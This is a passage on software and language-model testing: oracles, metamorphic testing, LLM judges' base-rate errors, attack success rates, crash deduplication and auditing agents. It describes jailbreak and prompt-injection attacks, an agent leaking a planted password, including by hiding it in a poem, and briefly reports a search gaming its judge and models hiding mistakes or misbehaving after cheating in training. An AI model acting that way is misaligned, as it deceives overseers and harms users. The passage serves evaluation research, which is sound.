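The nearest equivalent to an unexecuted line is a neuron whose output is exactly zero in every test. As Pei and colleagues note, such a neuron has no influence on the neurons after it, so the developer learns nothing from the tests about its outgoing connections. This reasoning only supports a threshold of zero, though, at which a handful of images may cover nearly every neuron. The reasoning hardly applies to many language models, because their neurons seldom output exactly zero.

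Even when a neuron really has not activated during testing, knowing this gives the developer little help in writing a new test. A programmer who reads an unexecuted line and sees that it handles discounts can write a test with a discount. An uncovered neuron has no such description. Its effect depends on thousands of other neurons, and a prompt that activates it may have nothing to do with any failure.

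## Deciding whether an output is a failure

Only someone who knows that a price can't be negative can recognise the shop program's price of −10 as a failure. Coverage doesn't provide that knowledge, so a tester also needs an oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input. They regard it as a bottleneck for automated testing, since a tool that generates a million inputs is of little use if a person has to check a million outputs.

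In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described the programs whose output is hardest to check, which she called non-testable. People write such a program "in order to determine the answer in the first place", so they have no answer to compare its output with. One example is a program that calculates a digit of pi nobody has calculated before. People who test language models have a related problem, because a question can have thousands of acceptable replies and nobody can list them in advance.

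An oracle can go wrong by accepting incorrect behaviour or by rejecting correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle can be both.

### What a crash misses

The crash oracle is nearly complete, because a correct program hardly ever crashes. It is far from sound, since it would accept a compiler that printed unrelated text instead of compiling. This imbalance suits fuzzing, because even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many runs. If one harmless run in a thousand raised a false alarm, ten million runs would produce 10,000 worthless reports. Crashes also take no extra work to detect, since the operating system already reports them, and an engineer can usually confirm one by running the input again.

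Some memory errors don't cause a crash. Suppose a program written in C reserves eight bytes for a user name, and the next byte in memory records whether the user is an administrator. A nine-letter name overwrites that byte. The program keeps running, possibly with the user now recorded as an administrator, and the fuzzer doesn't detect the error.

Sanitizers add checks to a program so that it stops when it makes an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. AddressSanitizer, which Google engineers published in 2012, leaves a forbidden zone around each piece of memory the program reserves and checks every read and write against a map of these zones. If the program writes a ninth letter into space reserved for eight, the letter lands in a forbidden zone, and the program stops with a report of where the error happened. Programs typically run about half as fast with these checks. Other sanitizers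 detect when a program uses memory it never filled, or when two parts of it change the same memory without coordination.

A sanitizer turns a silent error into a crash, which the fuzzer can detect without any changes. But sanitizers only enforce rules that hold for practically every program, so they don't check a rule like "prices are not negative".

### Comparing two versions

Differential testing works around a missing oracle by giving the same input to two programs that should agree. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who called the second program a pseudo-oracle. Ideally, a different team writes the second program, perhaps in a different programming language.

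Microsoft Excel counts two days between 28 February and 1 March 1900 because it treats 1900 as a leap year. A correct date program counts one. A tester who compares the two learns that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the rule for leap years. Comparing Excel with Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet, would not have revealed the error, because Microsoft copied the bug from Lotus so that dates would match. Agreement between two programs is therefore good evidence of correctness only if they are independent.

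The same method works for neural networks, and DeepXplore used it on image classifiers. A tester could ask two language models at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc. If one answers 85 °C and the other 100 °C, at least one is wrong. Two models almost never write the same reply to an open-ended question, so the tester needs a way to decide whether the replies agree, which is another oracle problem. Disagreement may also be intentional, because two companies can have different rules about, say, medical advice.

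Comparing two versions of one model avoids the last difficulty. Software engineers do this in regression testing, where the previous version of a program is the oracle for the new one. A developer could send the same 10,000 prompts to both versions and read only the new version's answers to prompts the old one refused. This would miss harmful requests that both versions answer.

### Comparing two outputs of one program

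Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester checks a relation that should hold between its outputs for different inputs. In an example from Barr and colleagues, a program p calculates eˣ. Since eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 for any a, p(0.3) × p(−0.3) should be 1, apart from rounding. If the program returns 1.35 and 0.75, the product is 1.0125, and the tester knows there is a fault without knowing that the second value should be 0.74. But a program that calculated 2ˣ by mistake would pass, because 2⁰·³ × 2⁻⁰·³ is also 1.

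The relation can also be an inequality. A search engine should find at least as many pages for "cats or dogs" as for "cats", whatever those pages are.

For a language model, one useful relation is that translating a harmful request should not change whether the model refuses it. This would catch a model that refuses in English and answers in Zulu. Because replies are partly random, the tester has to compare refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses the English version 19 times out of 20 and the Zulu version 11 times out of 20. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Barr and colleagues describe work on such statistical relations for programs whose output varies between runs.

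A metamorphic test that checks whether a model treats a harmful request the same way in two languages requires a way to recognise refusals, which is usually easier than recognising harm. The test won't detect a model that answers the request in both languages. The tester also has to choose the metamorphic relation carefully, because some small changes to a prompt should change the reply, such as replacing "my house" with "my neighbour's house" in a question about opening a lock.

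Both methods find inconsistencies. To decide whether a particular reply is harmful, red-teamers still need a judge.

### What 96% accuracy means when failures are rare

LLM-Fuzzer's judge is a good example because its developers measured it carefully. Yu and colleagues put 100 questions into each of their 77 templates and sent the results to ChatGPT, which gave 7,700 responses. Four researchers labelled all the responses by hand in about three days and voted on the doubtful ones. The team trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 80% of the labelled responses and tested it on the other 20%, with no question appearing in both sets. RoBERTa judged 96.16% of the test responses correctly and took 37 seconds, compared with 92.01% and 87 minutes for GPT-4.

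Even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the responses it flags when few responses are harmful. Suppose a red-teaming run produces 50,000 responses, 1% of them are harmful, and the judge is right 96% of the time on harmful and harmless responses alike. It correctly flags 480 of the 500 harmful responses and wrongly flags 1,980 (4%) of the 49,500 harmless ones. Only 480 of the 2,460 flagged responses, or just under 20%, are harmful.

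The same judge does much better when failures are common:

| Truly harmful responses | Real failures flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24,000 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 10% | 4,800 | 1,800 | 73% |
| 1% | 480 | 1,980 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 1,998 | 2% |

When a model fails less often, a judge with the same error rates will be wrong about a larger share of the outputs it flags. A judge that worked well on an easily broken model from 2023 may therefore be nearly useless on a model that seldom fails.

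LLM-Fuzzer's judge flagged 94.12% of the harmful test responses and 2.71% of the harmless ones. Together with the judge's overall accuracy, these rates imply that about 36% of the test responses were harmful, so 95% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of responses were harmful, 26% of its flags would be correct.

A judge's error rate also depends on the replies it classifies. In the single-question runs on GPT-3.5, LLM-Fuzzer stopped at the first flag and needed 225 queries on average, so the judge flagged fewer than one reply in 200. Its false-flag rate in these runs must have been far below 2.71%, perhaps because most replies were plain refusals. But because flags were so rare, wrongly flagging even one reply in 500 would have produced nearly half of the 97 successes.

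Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, report a real case with few failures. They attacked two old Llama models by adding machine-generated strings to harmful requests. One team member labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and counted 48 (4.6%) as successful attacks. The team then ran eight automatic evaluators on the same responses. The table shows four of them, with the number of correct flags calculated from the reported errors.

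| Evaluator | Right flags | False flags | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 35 |

OpenAI's moderation tool was right on 92% of the responses, but only 13 of its 58 flags were correct. A judge that flagged nothing would have been right on 95%. Accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge when failures are rare, and the share of flags that a person confirms is more informative.

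### The effect on attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how a judge's mistakes change the reported attack success rate. If α is the true rate, then on average

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. In the example with 1% harmful responses, the reported rate is 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99 = 4.9%, almost five times the true rate.

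A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α and correct the result. But when failures are rare, a small error in the false positive rate changes the corrected result a lot. If the false positive rate were 4.5% instead of 4%, a reported 4.9% would imply a true rate of about 0.5%, half the earlier figure.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee that their reported failure rates are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail on half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. This could happen if, for example, the judge's true and false positive rates are 90% and 30% on the first system's replies, but 76% and 16% on the second's. The first system appears less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems' replies.

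The choice of judge also affected Wan and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2 and Llama-3. Checking by hand, they found successful attacks in 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's, a difference well within chance. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama-3 look clearly worse. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama-3 look better, though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The moderation tool reads only the response, not the request, and 32 of its 34 false flags for Llama-3 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool may have flagged these refusals because they mentioned the subject of the request.

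Studies also disagree about which model is the best judge. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT on responses they had labelled, while Ugarte and colleagues found GPT-3.5 more accurate than GPT-4 in their own tests. These models are now obsolete, but the disagreement is a reason to test a judge on the target's own replies.

### How a search exploits a judge

The judge makes some mistakes even without a search, but a search makes them more frequent because an output wrongly judged a failure earns the same reward as a real failure.

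When a judge makes errors, repeated attempts can produce a high attack success rate even if the model never fails. Suppose a target refuses every request and the judge wrongly flags 4% of refusals, independently each time. After ten attempts at one question, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%. After 50 attempts it is 87%. A tester who made 50 attempts per question and counted a question as broken at the first flag would report an attack success rate of about 87%.

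A search that uses its earlier results can multiply a judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags a template's odd replies as failures, LLM-Fuzzer would keep the template, and later mutants are likely to produce the same odd replies. When the search uses the judge's score as its fitness, it can move towards such replies before the judge flags any of them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judges cope with such attacks. The team ran five methods of attack on four open models, with 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. A first judge picked out the replies that seemed harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5. Only 1,437, or 22%, reached 3, the level that counted as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, with 78% harmful, but it also reports that the ratings became less common from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.)

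The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the rated replies, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests.

Every reply in the sample had already seemed harmful to one judge, so the sample included few plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The result therefore does not mean that judges are wrong about half of everything a model writes. But flagged replies are the ones a red-teamer needs to check, and a second judge was little help with them.

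The judge's errors inflated the measured success rate most for repeated sampling. One such attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and selects the reply that a judge considers most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks by the judge's count, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of the judge's flags that people had confirmed.

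The evidence about gradual optimisation is less clear. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, so the later steps did little to make the outputs more harmful. But if the attacks had been getting better at fooling the judges, the judges' scores should have risen consistently, and they did not.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a clearer example from a different kind of search. One language model rated code from 1 to 5, and a second rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. In one rewrite, the second model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The first model then returned text without any ratings, and the surrounding program filled in a 3 for each. Since 3 was closer to the reference scores than the usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program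 selected the placeholder as the best instructions so far.

This is one engineer's account of an early prototype, but it is useful because the fault was in ordinary code. A search can exploit an error in a mechanical check as well as a judge's misreading of an output.

### More judges, better instructions and human checks

The obvious remedy is to add a second judge. In the example with 50,000 responses, suppose a second judge with the same accuracy reviews the 2,460 flags and errs independently of the first. It would confirm 96% of the 480 real failures, or about 461, and 4% of the 1,980 false alarms, or about 79. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 20% to 85%.

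Judges often make the same mistakes. *Coin Flip* tested each judge on the replies that all the other judges had got wrong. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of replies overall were right on only 17% to 30% of these. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, just as Excel and Lotus 1-2-3 both wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year. A panel of judges can show which replies are doubtful, but its agreement is weak evidence that a flag is right.

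Another option is to hide the score from the attacker. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a panel of judges rates each reply on a written five-point scale, and the model that writes the attacks never receives the ratings, so it can't adapt to them. A fuzzing loop needs some feedback, but the tester can use one judge to guide the search and another to count failures. How much this helps depends on how different the two judges are. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an earlier attack on Llama 2, choosing replies with a separate scoring model instead of the final judge lowered the success rate only modestly. The attack's developers had trained both models in the same way, so the two may well have made many of the same mistakes.

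Written criteria probably help too. Wan and colleagues compared eight evaluators, and GPT-4o with explicit criteria and a yes/no answer came closest to the human labels. Its agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the instructions they compared differed in several ways, so the criteria may not fully explain the result. Wahi revised a judge's rubric over six rounds and found that the gains soon levelled off. The only reliable improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. Those results are also uncertain, because a language model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code samples.

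Criteria also let readers see what a study counted as harmful. Without a definition of harm, nobody can tell whether a judge made a mistake. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition.

Testers can correct the totals by checking a random sample of the flags. Suppose a tester reads 100 of the 2,460 flags, chosen at random, and confirms 20. The share of correct flags is then probably between 13% and 29%, so the run found between about 330 and 710 real failures. This estimate is rough, but much better than reporting all 2,460 flags as failures.

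Missed failures are harder to estimate. In this example, the judge passed 47,540 responses, 20 of which were harmful. The tester would have to read about 2,400 of these responses, on average, to find one harmful one. In *Coin Flip*, people rated only flagged replies for much the same reason, so the study can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

### When the right verdict depends on the situation

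For many of a language model's replies, no exact oracle can exist. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol is fatal. A nurse may need the number, and a person in despair should get a different reply. Both can type the same words, so no judge, however accurate, can determine from the text which of them is asking.

A list of forbidden requests can itself include harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered, two would not, and seven were borderline. With such prompts, the tester might count a harmless answer as a failure even though the judge correctly recognised that the model complied.

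Human labels don't settle whether an output is a failure either, because they depend on the rule the raters follow. For the *Coin Flip* study, people rated whether the model was willing to comply, so instructions for a crime could count as harmful even if they would not work. Wan and colleagues used a similar rule for weapons and hacking, but for fake news they required that the text could plausibly do harm. In one of their examples, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with a story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the story for violence, while two other evaluators treated it as parody, though it might well be a failure under a rule based on compliance.

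The label also depends on what the annotator knows. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who knows how to program can check whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

Needless refusals are also hard to identify. A model that declines to explain how to kill a Python process has made a mistake, since the question is about stopping a program. To recognise the mistake, the tester needs to know what the model should have answered, and has only the text to inspect. A metamorphic test can help by replacing "kill" with "stop". If the model then answers, the original refusal was probably a reaction to the word "kill".

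### Checking what an agent did

The argument is much weaker for agents, language models that can use tools such as email, files or a bank account. An agent's actions change something outside the conversation, and a program can often check the change. For example, STELLAR compared the state of the car's headlights with the user's request.

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, applies the idea to security. Its agents work in simulated settings such as an office or a bank. The user gives an ordinary task, and an attacker hides a different instruction in data the agent reads, such as an email. If the attacker wants a payment to a certain account, a short program checks the simulated bank for that payment after the run, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether the agent's final message sounds suspicious.

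A planted secret works in the same way. The tester puts an invented password in a file and hides an instruction on a web page telling the agent to email the password to a stranger. The tester then asks the agent to summarise several web pages, including that one. Afterwards, a program searches the outgoing mail for the password, and if it is there, the agent leaked it. Nobody has to guess whether the user wanted the password sent, because the tester wrote the user's request and it didn't include that.

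Such a check almost eliminates the base-rate problem. If it raises no false alarms, every flag is correct, even when only one run in 10,000 fails. A search also can't exploit a careless reader's mistakes, although it may still find a bug in the check.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, falls between the two approaches. A judge reads the record of what the agent did and counts an attack as successful only if a specified effect occurred, not if the agent merely read or repeated the malicious text. People checked equal numbers of reported successes and failures, and agreed with 94% of the verdicts from the judge that helped to build the tests and 98% of those from the judge in the final evaluation. Every error was a false success, so about 12% of the first judge's reported successes and 4% of the second's were wrong. The share was far higher in the *Coin Flip* study,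 where 78% of flags were wrong, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Some false successes remained even though the criterion was observable, which is a reason to use a program for the check where one can do it.

State checks take more work than a crash oracle because the tester has to write one for each goal. Like a crash oracle, they also miss failures they weren't written to detect. The program that searches for the password won't detect that the agent deleted the user's files instead, and it won't find the password if the agent encodes it first. The tester can add a search for common encodings, but an agent that hid the password in the first letters of a poem would still pass.

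## Counting distinct failures and comparing tools

Even with an oracle that identifies every failure correctly, the tester doesn't know how many faults the target has. The shop program, which has no lower limit on prices, gives a wrong result for an item priced at 20 with a discount of 21, 22 or any larger amount. A fuzzer could report thousands of such inputs, but a developer would fix them all with one check. Counting inputs instead of faults therefore overstates both how faulty the program is and how effective the fuzzer is.

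### Grouping crashes by where they happened

Deduplication groups crashes so that each bug counts once. A common method uses the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed, starting with the innermost. The tool takes the first few functions, often three to five, and condenses them into a short code called a stack hash. Crashes with the same hash count as one bug.

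*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Two functions, `f` and `g`, each pass text to `format`, which damages it. `format` passes the damaged text to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, and `output` crashes. The trace lists `output`, `prepare`, `format`, and then either `f` or `g`. Hashing the first three functions correctly gives one bug, but hashing all four gives two. If only the first two were hashed and another faulty function also damaged text before calling `prepare`, its crashes would get the same hash as those from `format`, and two bugs would count as one.

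AFL uses its record of jumps instead. It treats a crash as new if the run made a jump that no earlier crashing run made, or lacked a jump that every earlier crashing run made. This also overcounts, because inputs can reach the same faulty line by many routes.

### The test by repair

A stricter rule counts two crashing inputs as the same bug if one patch stops both crashes. This works because a fix usually covers more than the input that prompted it. A length check, for example, stops the crash for every input that is too long. The patch must be minimal, since a change that made the program reject every file would stop all the crashes and make them count as a single bug.

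Klees and colleagues applied this rule to cxxfilt, a small tool from GNU binutils. Their runs of AFL and AFLFast had produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL classified as unique. Developers had fixed most of the bugs in the meantime, so the team built 812 successive versions of the program and ran every input on every version to see which version stopped each crash. They compiled each version with sanitizers, because a change can rearrange memory and hide a bug without fixing it. They also split one large update into five fixes.

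Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the 57,142 inputs. Stack hashes gave a closer count but still reported 595 supposed bugs, 66 times the number of fixes. One bug accounted for 31,103 of the inputs and 362 of the hashes.

Stack hashes also hid bugs, because about 16% of them were shared by crashes from more than one bug. One of the nine bugs had only two crashing inputs, and both had hashes that also occurred with other bugs. A tester who kept one input per hash could easily have discarded both inputs and missed the bug.

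### How fuzzing papers compared their tools

Klees and colleagues ran the cxxfilt experiment as part of a review of 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing, and they found problems in every evaluation. Only about a quarter of the papers counted bugs directly, and most of the others counted crashing inputs after deduplicating them with stack hashes or AFL's rule. Nearly three fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs, although fuzzing is random and two runs of the same tool can differ greatly.

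To find out whether these shortcuts matter, the team compared AFL and AFLFast again, using more than 50,000 hours of processor time. On nm, the median over 30 runs was 400 crashing inputs for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast, but comparing single runs could have given the opposite result, since one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found about 800. The length of the run also made a difference. On gif2png, an image converter, AFL had found no crashing inputs after 13 hours and AFLFast had found nearly 40, but after 24 hours the counts were 39 and 52. The seed mattered too. On nm, AFLFast found over 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small non-empty one, with which AFL found 23.

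On cxxfilt, AFLFast's lead in "unique" crashes was far too large to be due to chance, but its lead in actual bugs was small and not quite statistically significant. Klees and colleagues recommended repeated runs of at least 24 hours, several seeds, statistical tests, and testing on programs whose bugs are already known. Coverage can't replace a count of bugs, since the two may rank good fuzzers differently.

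Even a count of real bugs depends on the run. Every run on cxxfilt found the same three bugs, but none found more than five of the other six. The count also depends on the tool. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) traced each failure in ten utility programs to a specific line of code and counted 24 distinct failures. Classic random fuzzing found 11 and AFL++ found 17. Both found the same four, which were all hangs rather than crashes.

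### Fuzzilli and BigSleep

Google runs two automatic bug finders on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, runs continuously and usually starts testing new code within hours. BigSleep, a language-model agent, reviews each day's code changes and writes a test program to demonstrate any bug it finds. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), written for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, compares the two tools' reports from April to September 2026.

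| What counts | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep filed more reports, but many of its early ones concerned configuration problems with little effect on security, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. Counting only vulnerabilities removes those and puts Fuzzilli far ahead. The last row leaves out reports that engineers marked as duplicates or intended behaviour, and reports that no fix referred to. This removes 79% of Fuzzilli's vulnerabilities and 53% of BigSleep's. Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, and BigSleep's lead of eight could easily be due to chance.

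One of Fuzzilli's reports shows why the last step, the test by repair, was necessary. Google's reporting system filed it on 11 May and closed it later that day because the test program no longer caused a crash, though no developer had worked on the report. Groß thinks it was most likely a duplicate that the system had missed because its stack trace was slightly different, and that the crash disappeared when somebody fixed the original bug.

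The overlap between the tools is also uncertain. The bug tracker showed an overlap of 25%, which is about 16 of 66 if it is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. This is probably because engineers fix a bug soon after the first report, before the slower tool can find it. Separate experiments therefore tested how far the tools' abilities overlap, using vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and gave an estimate of roughly 60%. On either figure, a substantial share of the bugs could be found by only one tool. Groß recommends using both, but could not say which finds bugs more cheaply.

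The comparison gave three different answers even though V8 bugs have a good oracle, an experienced team to sort the reports, and patches to check them against. The agents' results also vary from run to run. *Wake 5* (2026), a paper on a testing framework for blockchain programs, describes two agent runs on the same fuzzing task, one with six reported findings in 84 hours and the other with ten in 28 hours.

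A fuzzer and a reasoning agent should find partly different bugs. According to Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, a model can build a well-formed ZIP archive around a malicious file, while a fuzzer can try millions of variations per second. The oracle also affects which bugs each one finds. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers software that breaks its own implicit rules, which rarely causes failures that automated tools detect. For example, a reader of the code can notice that a safety setting has no effect, even though nothing crashes.

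This division of labour may not last. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, had an agent read the source code of seven Java libraries and write a program to generate inputs for each. Adding mutation and coverage guidance significantly increased the branch coverage achieved by human-written generators, but not by the agent's. The study didn't compare bugs found, so the result doesn't contradict Groß, but it suggests that an agent with access to the code can do some of the work that mutation used to do.

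### Why retraining is not a patch

Suppose red-teaming finds three prompts that make the tutor model break its rule against giving complete solutions. In the first, a student has an assignment due in an hour. In the second, the deadline is tonight. In the third, the user claims to be a teacher who needs an answer key. The two deadline prompts probably exploit the same weakness, and the teacher prompt a different one. With an ordinary program, a developer could check whether the failures share a cause by fixing the first one and running the other inputs again.

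A model has no faulty line to correct, so the developer can instead train it further, with the first prompt as an example and a refusal as the desired reply. If the model learns to refuse only that wording, the other two prompts still work, and the test by repair counts three faults. If it learns to refuse anyone who mentions homework, all three prompts stop working and the test counts one fault, but the tutor is now useless. The count depends on how broadly the training generalises, which the developer doesn't control. A programmer can read a software patch and judge whether it is minimal, but further training can change billions of parameters at once, and nobody can tell by reading them which failures the changes repair.

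Training may also change behaviour unrelated to the example. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies a case called emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks starts to misbehave in other situations. Software patches can also break other features, but developers usually have tests for those features, and they know which parts of the program use the code they changed.

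Researchers have started to use language models to look for both problems. To test whether a repair works beyond one wording, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) has an auditing model invent new scenarios instead of reusing known templates. For jailbreaks, the auditor must invent its own disguise for a harmful request, and the scoring doesn't reward a model for also refusing harmless requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a search for side effects. The auditor gets descriptions of an unwanted trait and the training topic, with instructions not to ask about either directly. It then holds 20 ten-turn conversations with a model and tries to bring out the trait on other topics. The 50 most worrying prompts for each model go into a common pool, and every model answers the whole pool.

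With such checks, a developer could run a rough version of the test by repair. Suppose each of the tutor prompts succeeds in about 40 of 100 tries, and the developer retrains the model on only the first. If the two deadline prompts now succeed in 2 and 3 tries and the teacher prompt still succeeds in 39, the deadline prompts probably shared a weakness. But another training run might give a different grouping, and the developer would first have to check that the model hadn't started refusing more requests of every kind.

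Most red-teaming does much less than this. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that current methods show the defender that an agent failed but not which condition made the failure possible, so defenders tend to respond with general screening. Testers who want to count distinct failures therefore rely on features of the prompt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, counts unique confirmed vulnerabilities and rates their novelty by their distance from known prompts. Such a measure can count one weakness several times, as a stack hash can.

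An attack success rate counts the harmful requests for which an attack works, not the distinct faults in the model. The rate is 90% whether one jailbreak template works for 90 of 100 requests or each of those 90 needs a separate trick, though the first model might need one repair and the second might need 90.

### One prompt, several tries

Language model failures are harder to reproduce than crashes because a model's replies to the same prompt are partly random. *ChainFuzzer* (2026), which tests agents that use several tools in sequence, needs prompts that reliably make the agent take a particular series of steps. Only 9.5% of its initial prompts worked five times out of five, but 92.5% did after ChainFuzzer revised them.

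For red-teaming, this means that the success rate depends on the number of tries. Many studies count a request as broken if any of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent try has probability p = 5% of producing a failure, the same model has a failure rate of 5% with one try, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% with ten, and 92% with fifty. These are real failures, unlike the false flags that a judge accumulates over many tries, but each percentage measures the chance of at least one failure in a different number of tries.

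The formula applies to each request separately, so a tester can't use the average success rate across requests. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering each of 100 harmful requests. After one try per request, it will have answered about five of them, and after ten tries per request, it will have answered about 40 at least once. Another model always answers five of the requests and never answers the other 95. Its average is also 5%, but after ten tries per request it will still have answered only five.

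Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. On an older Llama 2 model, about 20% of single tries succeeded at nearly every temperature, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to many others that had practically none at lower temperatures. Over 49 tries, a small chance on each try becomes a probable success.

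A model can therefore look perfectly safe in a test with one try per request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B without any jailbreak, and none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, a judge counted 50% of the requests as successful, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. A simpler check, which only looks for typical refusal phrases, gave 100%, partly because some replies were incoherent and contained no such phrases.

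### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and they must measure those quantities accurately. Differences in the number of tries violate the first condition even if the judge is perfect, while judge errors violate the second.

Their main example is a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared a new attack with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a machine-optimised string of characters to a request, and it succeeded on 31% of requests. The new attack varied the model's settings instead of the request, and it succeeded on 89%. But GCG got one reply per request, while the new attack got 392 and used the most promising. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so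 the comparison can't show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested plain repetition by sending 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with the same requests and about 50 tries, the best method reached 88% on this model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The judges differed, and some of the 160 requests were harmless to begin with, so the 83% does not measure danger. But both problems also affect the jailbreaks' rates, and a new method should at least beat the same number of plain repetitions.

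Changing the number of tries can even reverse the ranking of two methods. On Vicuna, another old open model, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, with a method that repeatedly rewords it. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply per request, while rewording succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the team gave DeepInception five replies and cut rewording to a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. The second comparison is fairer but still not equal, because rewording needs extra calls to the model to write and check its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues advise reporting the success rate at several numbers of tries, and testing the unaltered requests with the same number of tries.

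An attack's settings raise the same issue. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 combinations of settings for an attack that writes requests in an invented code. On the small model Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of 100 requests and the average one on 16%, while every request succeeded with at least one combination. Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three figures. The 100% also reflects 36 tries per request, so repeating the best combination 36 times would show how much of the increase comes from varying the settings.

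The right rate depends on the threat. A determined attacker can send a request 50 times and needs only one useful reply, so the rate for 50 tries is relevant. The single-try rate better represents a student who asks the tutor once and gets a full solution by accident.

### Auditing agents

In red-teaming, the closest equivalent to BigSleep is an auditing agent, a language model that plans its own probes instead of mutating a stored prompt. The best-known is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source. Anthropic had already used auditing agents for its reports on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, arguing that people can't test the full range of a model's behaviour by hand.

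An audit in Petri starts from a seed instruction that describes what to investigate, such as whether the target will hide a mistake from its employer. The auditor invents a company, writes the messages and the results of any tools the target uses, and reacts to what the target does. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains. A judge then scores the transcript. Petri 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions.

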